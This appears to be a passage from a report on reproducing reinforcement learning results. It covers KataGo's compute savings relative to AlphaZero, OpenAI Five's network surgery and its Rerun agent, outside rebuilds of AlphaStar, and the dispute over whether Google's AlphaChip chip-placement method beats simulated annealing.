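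David Wu wrote KataGo at Jane Street, which also paid for much of the computing. He kept AlphaZero's basic loop but made many changes. He estimated what each change contributed by removing one at a time in training runs of about two days and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Change | How it helps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search length | A full search on about a quarter of moves and a quick one on the rest produce more finished games for the same computation | 1.37× |
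| Forced exploration | The search has to try some unusual moves, and the extra visits stay out of the training data unless a move proves good | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Each part of the network gets a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | The network gets a second learning signal from every position | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | The network gets feedback on which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65× |
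| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives facts such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55× |

The gains measured in the short tests multiply to a factor of about 9. Wu's overall comparison with ELF OpenGo, which counts the network evaluations each project used for self-play and adjusts for network size, gives a factor of about 50. Wu thinks the short tests understate the gains, since several were still growing when the tests ended, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation account for some of the rest. The exact causes of much of the reduction in computation therefore remain unclear.

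The saving itself is well established. KataGo's main run in 2019 used about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days:

27 GPUs × 19 days ÷ 365 days per year ≈ 1.4 GPU-years.

ELF OpenGo's final network took about 74 GPU-years to produce, on the same model of GPU that KataGo used. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against that network when both ran equal numbers of simulations, and it also won when both had equal time.

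The comparison with AlphaZero is much rougher because AlphaZero used TPUs, and estimates of their speed relative to GPUs vary. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go run at about 41 TPU-years. Silver and colleagues wrote that a first-generation TPU was roughly as fast as Nvidia's Titan V when running a network, while Facebook's team found that each of its V100s generated moves about half as fast as a TPU did in AlphaGo Zero.

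The length of AlphaZero's run is even less certain. A total of 41 TPU-years corresponds to 5,000 TPUs running for three days. DeepMind's preprint gives 34 hours for Go, or 19 TPU-years, and the journal version gives 13 days, or 178 TPU-years. Depending on which figure is used, KataGo took between about 1/14 and 1/127 as many device-years as AlphaZero. The runs also ended at different strengths, and none of the totals includes development, such as Wu's earlier seven-day run on up to 35 GPUs.

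KataGo also benefited from earlier outside projects' public work. Wu took the idea of predicting the opponent's reply from Facebook's older Go program Darkforest, followed Leela Zero in starting with small networks, and used both projects' trained networks to measure KataGo's progress. By 2019, outsiders could reuse components from their own earlier projects, which were open to everyone, unlike DeepMind's.

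The computation needed for training continued to fall, which let a small team match the earlier result and then train a much stronger program. According to KataGo's own history, its next run overtook the 2019 result in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs, or about one GPU-year. Wu then kept that run going for 157 days on as many as 46 GPUs, about 18 GPU-years in all, and the final networks were more than 700 Elo points stronger than those of 2019. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning about ten games for every one lost.

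### Open Go and chess programs in 2026

KataGo has trained on volunteers' computers since November 2020. Its training site lists 1,520 contributors and 106 million games, about five times as many as AlphaZero played in its 2017 Go training run. The 15 largest contributors generated about 63 percent of the games. The project moved to transformer networks in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but in 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it by two games to one with a head start of two stones.

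In chess, volunteers had generated more than 2.5 billion games for Leela Chess Zero by June 2025. The program finished second to Stockfish in the 2025 TCEC championship and missed the 2026 final, which Stockfish won, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. Stockfish, which is also open source, owes part of its strength to Leela. For version 18, the Stockfish team set up a training process that can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. This form of distillation transfers what Leela's networks learned through self-play to a program with a much smaller network and a very different search.

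### Why outsiders succeeded

AlphaZero's game environments took very little computation to simulate and could be reproduced exactly. Facebook's Go simulator needed about 1.2 microseconds per move, so almost all the computation went into running and training the network. Two teams that implement the rules of chess correctly have identical environments, whereas the public copies of XLand only approximate the original.

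DeepMind's reward was equally clear. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so no team could misread it. Anyone could also measure a new program by playing it against public ones, whereas AdA's scores depend on a private reference agent.

AlphaZero's algorithm was simple and fairly robust. Training began from random weights, so outsiders did not need a starting checkpoint. DeepMind used almost the same settings for three different games, and Silver and colleagues report that repeated runs reached similar strength. An outside team that guessed a few settings slightly wrong still had a good chance of success.

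AlphaZero's training also works well with games from older versions of the network, which made the volunteer projects practical. Tian and colleagues found that their pool of training games typically came from more than 25 versions, and that changing networks in the middle of a game did little harm. A home computer could therefore spend an hour on a game with a slightly outdated network and still produce useful training data. It only had to download the network and send back the moves, the search results and the winner, so an ordinary internet connection was enough.

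## Long training runs in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, learned much more slowly from data that was even a few minutes old, so volunteers' home computers would have been of little use. OpenAI trained it on a large cluster over ten months, while both the game and the program's code kept changing. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for 44 days but needed twelve agents learning at once. Both games are open to the public, unlike the XLand environment, but outsiders lacked the processors, the training software and the lessons each lab had learned during its project.

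### Surgery on a running project

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's units. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that a typical game lasts 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the program, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Five copies of one recurrent network controlled the five heroes. The network learned through self-play using PPO, playing 80 percent of games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones.

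On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, though opponents abandoned more than 40 percent of the games it won. OpenAI had simplified the game by supporting only 17 of the 117 heroes, leaving out a few items, and using hand-written scripts to choose what to buy.

OpenAI expected to need new algorithms for Dota 2 but found that it mainly needed scale. Most of the research effort went into achieving and using that scale.

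The design changed about every two weeks. Valve, Dota 2's developer, released three new versions of the game during the run, and OpenAI gradually added heroes and items and gave the network more information. Changes like these can alter the number of inputs or the size of the network, so most teams would train a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead used a method it named surgery, which adapts the trained weights to the new design with as little loss of skill as possible.

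In the simplest case, a layer of the network turns its inputs x into Wx, where W is a table of trained weights. To add new inputs u, the team extended the table with zeros:

[W 0] · (x, u) = Wx + 0 · u = Wx

At first the altered network plays exactly as before. If the new information is useful, training then moves the zeros to better values.

Other changes needed more care:

- When the team doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, zeros would have left the new units identical to one another, and they could never have learned different things. The team used small random weights instead, as large as it could make them without noticeably weakening the program.
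- New actions appeared in a small share of training games at first, and the team slowly raised the share to 100 percent. When it once handed the network a new action all at once, the program played worse overall, because it adapted its strategy to players who misused the action.
- After each operation, the learner ran for several hours with a learning rate of zero, so that its internal averages could settle before the weights changed again.

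OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many failed ones. The last major surgery moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

Surgery could add parts to the network but not easily remove them, so the network kept receiving obsolete inputs that the team had fixed at constant values, much like AdA's unused inputs. When a team member replaced 128 leftover numbers with zeros, the altered program won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered one, and the team never found out why.

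### Rerun: the same recipe without the history

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final code, network and version of the game, and named it Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Computation for updating the weights | About 770 petaflop/s-days by the match with OG | About 150 petaflop/s-days |
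| GPUs updating the weights | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| CPU cores running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Changes during training | More than 20 surgeries and many experiments with settings | A simple schedule for four settings |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98 percent of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The original run used about five times as much computation as Rerun:

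770 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.1

So training with the final design took about a fifth of the computation, and the rest went to finding that design and training under ones the team later replaced. Rerun also ended up much stronger than OpenAI Five, so matching OpenAI Five would have taken even less. But Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because the final code and environment came out of the first run.

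Finding the recipe probably took more than five times the resources needed to execute it. The figure for OpenAI Five excludes staff time, small experiments, false starts and everything before the last restart. It also excludes OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one Dota 2, which provided the project's first interface to the game and an early version of its training system.

Even with the recipe, the cost was high. If all 1,024 GPUs ran throughout, Rerun used

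1,024 GPUs × 55 days ÷ 365 days per year ≈ 154 GPU-years,

about twice as much as Facebook's ELF OpenGo, plus the CPUs for running the games. An outside team would also have had to write the software, whereas Rerun used OpenAI's own.

Surgery saved the project a lot of time. Rerun took about two months, so restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months instead of ten, although Berner and colleagues note that in practice they would have made fewer changes. However, OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached with nearly the same final design, which suggests that OpenAI Five's training history had limited its skill. There was only one run of each kind, so luck could account for part of the difference.

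The Divine Rapier is a clearer example of how results can depend on a run's history. This powerful item drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI added it to the original run in November 2018 without trouble. But when the team trained from scratch with every item available from the start, agents began to use the Rapier and their skill fell. The agents kept improving when the team repeated the experiment with the Rapier banned.

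Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of the changes explains this. In the original run, the heroes already shared all their rewards as a team when the Rapier was added. In the new run they were still partly selfish, and an item that can change hands may have made each hero's rewards too erratic to learn from. An outsider who copied only the final list of items and settings could have hit the same failure with no way to trace it. The same weakness affected another long project, Facebook's Go prototype, which could not be reproduced and whose code had changed during training.

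### AlphaStar's human games and its league

StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who gather resources, build bases and command armies on a partly hidden map. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. In a joint project, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, gave outsiders a good starting point by releasing a programming interface to the game and a collection of human games (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). The standard RL agents tested in the paper made no significant progress on the full game.

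Trial and error rarely discovers a good strategy in StarCraft. An agent that knows how to fight with ground troops will usually lose at first if it tries aircraft, because it has to build the right things in the right order and then use them well. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore began with imitation:

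1. The network learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games, and then trained further on 16,000 wins by very strong players. The result already played better than 84 percent of ranked humans.
2. RL started from this network. A penalty kept the agent's choices close to those of the imitator.
3. In some training games, the agent also earned reward for following the building order of a randomly chosen human game, which kept many strategies in use.

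In a smaller test with one race and one map, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. An agent that used human data in all three ways reached 1,540.

Ordinary self-play has a further weakness in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, so an agent that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles. DeepMind's answer was a league of current agents and saved copies of earlier ones, with three kinds of agent:

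- Main agents try to beat everyone. Half of their games use a rule that favours difficult opponents, in which the chance of meeting opponent B is proportional to (1 − P)ᵖ. Here P is the agent's probability of beating B, and a larger exponent p puts more weight on the hardest opponents.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters look for strategies that the whole league handles badly.

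The exploiters do not have to become good all-round players. They give the main agents problems to solve, and they often return to the imitator's weights to look for something new. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so DeepMind trained twelve agents in parallel, each on 32 TPU devices:

12 agents × 32 devices × 44 days ÷ 365 days per year ≈ 46 device-years.

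The nine exploiters used three quarters of this. In the smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 and made the league as a whole much harder to exploit.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. DeepMind published pseudocode, the network design and the settings, but not runnable training code or trained weights.

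### Rebuilding AlphaStar with less compute

Two companies in China built their own versions of DeepMind's AlphaStar. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained *TStarBot-X* on Tencent's cloud. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) built *SCC* at the Beijing company inspir.ai, starting from the ideas in the first announcement of AlphaStar, before they knew all the details. Wang and Peng (2019) presented an early version of *SCC* at the NeurIPS conference.

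| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Maps | Four | One | One |
| Camera limits what the agent sees | Yes | No | No |
| Human games for imitation | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Parameters | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| Simultaneous training games | 192,000 | 6,720 | About 1,000 per agent |
| Processors | 384 TPU devices | 144 V100 GPUs | Not published |
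| Length of RL training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days |
| Main result against people | Grandmaster on Battle.net | Won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players | Beat two professionals 2–0 each |

TStarBot-X used about 22 GPU-years, around half as many device-years as AlphaStar. The difference in computing power was much larger, partly because each of AlphaStar's TPU devices had eight cores. Han and colleagues calculated that AlphaStar generated training data 73 times as fast as their system and learned from it 30 times as fast.

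At that scale, copying DeepMind's method did not work. Tencent's team first built a small league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving, but in several attempts the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The exploiters tried few other units or strategies, so playing against them gave the main agent little incentive to learn anything else.

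Part of the trouble was the weights from which exploiters started training. AlphaStar's exploiters could return to the imitator's weights and quickly catch up with the main agent. Tencent's imitator was weaker, and exploiters that went back to it never caught up. The SCC team also found that exploiters took longer and longer to train from the imitator as the league grew stronger. Tencent let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still had a chance of winning, and the SCC team started new exploiters from the current main agent. Two teams with limited compute changed the same part of the method, which is good evidence that DeepMind's version of it depends on scale.

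Tencent also replaced some exploration with human knowledge. The team trained six imitators on particular strategies and wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. SCC's team used no such rules and saved computation with a more efficient network that could learn from little human data. Under the same training settings, imitators trained on 4,638 games and on 105,034 games both peaked at a win rate slightly above 70 percent against the game's strongest non-cheating built-in opponent. The larger dataset helped only when the team also processed more examples per update.

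Neither program matched AlphaStar under the same rules. Each mastered one race on one map, against opponents of the same race, without AlphaStar's camera restriction. Neither team had access to Battle.net, so both invited players instead. The two Master players Tencent invited normally played other races, which makes the 24 wins against them less impressive. But the invited players had one advantage over AlphaStar's anonymous opponents, because they knew what they were facing and could look for weaknesses over several games. The SCC team also asked some of them to try unusual tricks.

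SCC's victories over professionals are most comparable to AlphaStar's demonstration matches of December 2018, when an early version of AlphaStar, playing one race on one map with no camera limit, won all ten games against two professionals. SCC came close to matching that version's capability, though it played only four games against professionals.

Tencent released its code and trained weights, so later teams could start from a working league. Other teams made the game easier to learn. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* describes agents that choose among action sequences taken from expert play, which reduces the number of choices about tenfold.

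### Training software as a barrier

OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 shows why the software connecting the machines matters. At first, the actors sent their data only after a game ended. By then the data could be several hours old, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, actors sent data after about every 30 seconds of play and fetched new weights about once a minute. In smaller experiments, data about eight versions out of date, or a few minutes old, slowed learning considerably. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

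A team therefore needs software that keeps thousands of processors closely in step. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), mainly from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, argue in *SRL* that the public did not have such software. They write that OpenAI and DeepMind had neither released their large training systems nor explained how they worked. This is slightly too strong, because Berner and colleagues had published a diagram of OpenAI's system, Rapid, with the numbers of machines and the timing of messages, though outsiders still had no software to run.

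Among the open-source alternatives, the widely used libraries RLlib and ACME could train on several GPUs only within a single machine, and SeedRL supported only one learner. Many libraries also required jobs such as running the game and choosing the actions to share a machine, so one processor could sit idle while another was overloaded.

SRL, which is open source, splits training into three jobs (running the environment, choosing actions and updating the weights) and can assign each to different machines. Each CPU process also runs several copies of the environment in turn, so it can work on one copy while another waits for an action. With eight A100 GPUs for training, SRL's top speed was 6 to 21 times that of RLlib, depending on the environment, partly because SRL could use more CPU cores. With equal numbers of cores, SRL was about 2 to 19 times as fast.

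The most relevant test of SRL repeated OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. In a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, hiders learn to build shelters, seekers learn to use ramps to get in, and hiders then learn to lock the ramps away. Mei and colleagues used the same environment configuration, network and PPO settings as OpenAI and observed the same stages of behaviour. The other open-source systems they tried could not handle training at this scale. When it computed actions on CPUs, SRL reached the final stage up to three times as fast as OpenAI had reported, and with GPUs it was up to five times as fast.

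The repeated behaviour is strong evidence for OpenAI's original finding. The speed comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had not published how much hardware it used, and Mei and colleagues increased the batch size and number of workers up to fourfold in their tests. The team also had a link to the original project through Yi Wu, who co-authored both papers.

SRL then solved a harder version, with a playground twice the size, using more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 A100 GPUs. A university-led group was evidently able to build software for large experiments, given a cluster that size. But Rerun used more than three times as many CPU cores, and the SRL experiments did not include Dota 2 or full games of StarCraft II.

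It is unclear whether any outside team has reproduced OpenAI Five. OpenAI's Rerun reproduced it only on the restricted version of the game, and a system that played all 117 heroes would go beyond the original. Adding the other heroes may not be a huge step, since in a short OpenAI test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17. An outside team would also have to choose between the 2019 version of the game, which would allow a fair comparison with OpenAI Five, and the current version, which would allow matches against today's players.

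## The dispute over Google's AlphaChip

AlphaChip is Google's RL method for arranging the parts of a computer chip. Outsiders who wanted to test it had an easier start than the teams that rebuilt AlphaStar. Google published most of its training software in 2022 and a trained checkpoint in 2024, and training on one design costs a few thousand dollars at cloud prices. Yet more than five years after the method appeared in *Nature*, its inventors and a team at the University of California, San Diego still disagree about whether it beats older methods. Google has not released the chip designs behind its results.

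### How the method places blocks

A chip design contains a very large number of standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits, and a smaller number of big rectangular blocks called macros, such as memory arrays. Macro placement means choosing where the macros go so that they don't overlap and there is room for the cells and wires. Shorter wires generally save power and help signals arrive on time. Engineers learn a layout's true quality only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire. Because this is slow, placement programs use a quicker estimate called the proxy cost.

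Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, in their 2021 *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a policy to do this job:

1. The software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. The policy places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. One finished layout is a rollout.
3. A second program positions the clusters. It pulls connected parts together, as springs would, and pushes overlapping parts apart.
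4. The software computes the proxy cost, and the policy receives the negative of that number as its reward.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula as

proxy cost = wirelength + γ · density + λ · congestion

The wirelength term estimates each connection by the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around its end points. Density is the average for the fullest 10 percent of grid cells, and congestion is the average of the highest 5 percent of estimates of wiring demand. With both weights at 0.5, one layout of Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, scores

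0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973 ≈ 0.848,

and lower is better. The formula contains no term for timing.

The *Nature* paper stated that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that were as good as or better than human ones on all key measures. It compared RL layouts for five blocks with those from human designers and from RePlAce, a placement program from San Diego. The RL layouts had the smallest worst-case timing violation on all five blocks but the shortest wires on only one.

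### What stayed inside Google

Google pre-trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs before applying it to a new block. The six-hour figure excludes this pre-training. Google has released none of the TPU blocks used for pre-training or testing.

Google's public code, Circuit Training, supplies the components that position the clusters and compute the proxy cost only as a compiled program, which outsiders can run but not read. The release also lacked the code for simulated annealing, one of the older methods in the *Nature* comparison. Compute was a smaller obstacle, although the original used 16 GPUs and 512 collectors, the programs that produce layouts for the learner.

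The paper and the code also differed. Cheng and colleagues found that the paper set the density and congestion weights in the proxy cost to 0.01 each, while the code set them to 1.0 and 0.5. Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both. The code also took as input a starting position for every component from commercial design software, a step the paper had not mentioned.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, maintain that the method is fully open source. They point out that anyone can read and change every line of the RL code, and say they supplied the two components in compiled form for speed. They also report that a separate Google team reran the original code, then wrote its own implementation, and obtained the published results both times. This is good evidence against a simple bug or a lucky run. But the team worked inside Google, and Goldie and colleagues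 do not mention it running any new test of the older methods.

### The San Diego test of 2023

Andrew Kahng, who leads the San Diego work with Chung-Kuan Cheng, did not initially oppose the method. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a commentary calling the results seemingly magical. Kahng also had a stake in the comparison, having helped create RePlAce.

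The San Diego team worked out what the two compiled components do and wrote open versions of them. It then ran Circuit Training on three open designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, using 45- and 12-nanometre chip technologies (smaller numbers mean newer generations). The team compared the results with those from other methods, including human experts, simulated annealing, RePlAce and a commercial placer from Cadence.

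Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s and involves no learning. The program starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that worsen it, which helps the program escape poor arrangements. In most of the cases Cheng and colleagues tested, annealing and human experts produced better layouts than Google's method.

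The team skipped pre-training. It wrote in its project's online FAQ, quoted in Communications of the ACM, that it could not repeat this step because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the pre-training code. According to Circuit Training's own instructions, training from scratch gave results on Ariane comparable to or better than the paper's pre-trained ones.

Kahng retracted the *Nature* commentary in September 2023, and the notice cited new information about Google's methods.

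### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego team had not tested their method at all, mainly because it had skipped pre-training. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, they wrote, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. They also rejected the team's reason for skipping the step, arguing that pre-training only means running the same code on several designs.

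They had three further complaints about the set-up:

- The test used 26 collectors, about a twentieth of the original number, and half the GPUs.
- Training stopped too early. Of the four designs with public training curves, two were still improving at the end, and two showed an odd divergence partway through.
- The chip technologies were too old. Below 10 nanometres, wiring problems appear at lower densities, so the weights in the proxy cost might need changing for older technologies.

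These are reasonable objections to a claim that the *Nature* result is false. They are weaker against the claim that an outsider who follows Google's public instructions gets poor layouts, because the instructions did not require pre-training.

Goldie and colleagues also criticized the San Diego team for not sharing the processed circuit files behind the 45-nanometre results, despite more than ten requests. The San Diego team later acknowledged that it could not regenerate the clustered versions of its 2023 circuits, because the clustering program produces a different result each time it runs.

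### The San Diego team's second test

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, repeated the work with Google's newer code and the checkpoint Google released in 2024.

| | *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's checkpoint, and the team's own pre-training |
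| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on each design | Under six hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The San Diego team still had half the original hardware. It justified this by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which recommended a batch size that eight GPUs can handle and described extra collectors as a way to speed up training. The team's training ran about 2.6 times slower than Google's, so it allowed twice the suggested number of iterations.

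Google has shared one 7-nanometre design, a version of Ariane, so the reproduction could be compared directly with Google's own results. Google's best published run on it had a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego team reached 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 when starting from Google's checkpoint. On this design, at least, the outside team ran the software as well as Google had.

The main comparison covered three designs in three technologies. These are the results at 7 nanometres, with the best AlphaChip layout for each design:

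| Method | Wire, Ariane | Wire, BlackParrot | Wire, MemPool Group | Proxy cost, MemPool Group | Time, MemPool Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.01 m | 8.88 m | 27.2 m | 1.063 | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m | 7.27 m | 26.9 m | 1.139 | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 0.92 m | 6.72 m | 26.2 m | 1.593 | 36 minutes |
| Cadence's placer | 0.84 m | 6.10 m | 23.3 m | 1.541 | 65 minutes |
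| Human experts | 1.18 m | 6.52 m | 24.6 m | 1.614 | Under 12 hours |

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight. AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations than annealing in most cases. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, its wires were also 14 percent shorter than the human experts', though the experts generally did better on the two larger designs.

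On MemPool Group, AlphaChip had the best proxy cost of all five methods but also the longest wires, which shows a problem with using proxy cost as the method's goal. To examine this further, the team compared how 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane ranked by proxy cost and by the final measures. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for both timing measures.

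Goldie and colleagues had already answered a similar finding from 2023. They noted that machine learning often relies on weak proxies, and objected that the 2023 team had left out layouts with high proxy costs. Leaving those out tends to lower a correlation, but an engineer choosing between good layouts needs a score that can rank them.

Chance explains little of the difference in wire length. The team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane and ran annealing with ten seeds. Annealing produced wires that were 11 percent shorter on average, while AlphaChip's wire length varied by about 1.5 percent between runs. The differences in proxy cost are less certain. On Google's own Ariane, annealing scored 0.750 and the pre-trained AlphaChip scored 0.761. That gap is about as large as the usual variation between runs, and the team did not repeat the pre-trained runs in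 the same way.

AlphaChip was also less predictable. One run could produce a good layout while another with the same design, machine and seed made no progress.

The San Diego team had improved its annealing program since 2023. It now runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight, a technique from 1994. Even without these changes, the 2023 version had found lower proxy costs than the pre-trained AlphaChip on two of the three 45-nanometre designs. Goldie and colleagues had complained that Cadence's placer might be newer than their method, but on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the 2019 version of Cadence's tool still produced a layout with 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's.

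The cost difference was large. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, using the team's cloud prices, AlphaChip cost about

64 hours × $33.06 ≈ $2,100,

and annealing about

11.2 hours × $3.21 ≈ $36.

### Does pre-training rescue the method?

For each technology, the team made seven variants of Ariane by flipping the design or shifting its external connections. It pre-trained a policy on the variants, then fine-tuned it on the original design. In all three technologies, training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as starting from either this policy or Google's checkpoint. Google's researchers had reported in 2022 that training from scratch took five times as long.

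Pre-training helped much more on a large design. The team joined four copies of Google's Ariane into one design with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on it, but training succeeded when it started from Google's checkpoint or from a policy the team had pre-trained on smaller versions. Google's checkpoint led to a proxy cost of 0.707, better than the 0.772 from the team's own policy. This supports Google's view that training on varied designs is valuable. Annealing did better than both, reaching 0.693 in about a twentieth of the time.

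The team had trouble scaling up its own pre-training. With MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, pre-training worked on sets of three or four variants but failed on sets of five or seven. At 12 nanometres, it failed on every set. The team could not tell whether more computation would have helped, or whether its variants differed from the original by the wrong amount.

These failures show that the public instructions are not enough for an outside team to produce a checkpoint comparable to Google's. They do not show that Google's own pre-training fails, because the variants had the same internal logic and differed only in the position of their connections, whereas Google trained on 20 different blocks and evidently obtained a usable checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues list the scalability of the method and its pre-training among the claims that still need confirmation. They also state that Google's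 data and code were not fully available as of November 2025, and that they knew of no published outside reproduction.

### Production use and the *Nature* inquiry

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and 7 in the Axion processor, and say that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs. They also describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They write that licence terms prevent them from publishing a comparison with named commercial products.

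Markov (2024) suggests in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google may have used the method on less critical blocks simply because it was Google's own. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Their argument is stronger, because repeated use by engineers who could have chosen something else is good evidence that the layouts were at least competitive. But that use cannot show that a well-tuned annealing program would have done worse, and outsiders cannot check the blind study.

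Markov's article compares Google's publications with the San Diego results and with *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished 2022 manuscript by another group at Google. That group had access to the TPU blocks, and Markov reports that the group found little benefit from pre-training and better results from annealing. If so, the missing TPU data would not explain San Diego's findings. Outsiders cannot verify this account or the rebuttal from Goldie and colleagues, who say that an internal committee found the manuscript's conclusions unsupported and that RL results from their own scripts beat the manuscript's annealing program.

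Markov was also less independent than the article implied. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. By 2026, the publisher had attached a notice that it was investigating the article's content and disclosures. Readers can still check Markov's points about missing data against the public record, but the agreement between *Stronger Baselines* and San Diego should not count as a neutral reviewer's judgement.

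*Nature* opened its own inquiry in 2023 and attached a warning to the paper. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message from April 2024 in which an editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. In it, they disclosed that they had used starting positions and described a test on one more TPU block, where leaving those positions out did not worsen the results.

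In 2023, the San Diego team found that realistic starting positions shortened the wires by up to 10 percent. But with the newer code and the 7-nanometre Ariane, it found that they made little difference. Google's researchers were therefore probably right that this step matters little now, though they should have disclosed the step in 2021.

The inquiry let the paper stand but did not produce the results on public test designs that critics had most wanted. When Google released the checkpoint, Communications of the ACM asked for these results for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, but Google provided none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that the community could neither verify Google's claims nor call them wrong.

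The dispute also reached the courts after Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer behind *Stronger Baselines*, in 2022. Chatterjee (2023), in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, accused the company of retaliation and wrongful termination, and alleged fraud in the research. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement by a Google investigator that Chatterjee had admitted he had no evidence of fraud. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court ruled on the technical claims. Google's authors are not known to have replied to the second San Diego assessment.

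### Is the method or the copy at fault?

A reproduction tests both whether the method works and whether the copy is faithful. If the copy performs badly, at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but nobody can tell which from the result alone. It is therefore always possible for Google to point to some remaining difference, and for critics to reply that a method that works only with private inputs has not been shown to work.

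The two explanations are no longer equally plausible for every claim. In 2023, the copy lacked pre-training and most of the collectors, so Google's explanation was credible. By 2025, the San Diego team had Google's code and checkpoint, and had beaten Google's published score on the one design they had in common. A badly configured copy is now unlikely to explain AlphaChip's losses on the public designs. Old chip technology is also unlikely to explain them, since the losses continued at 7 nanometres.

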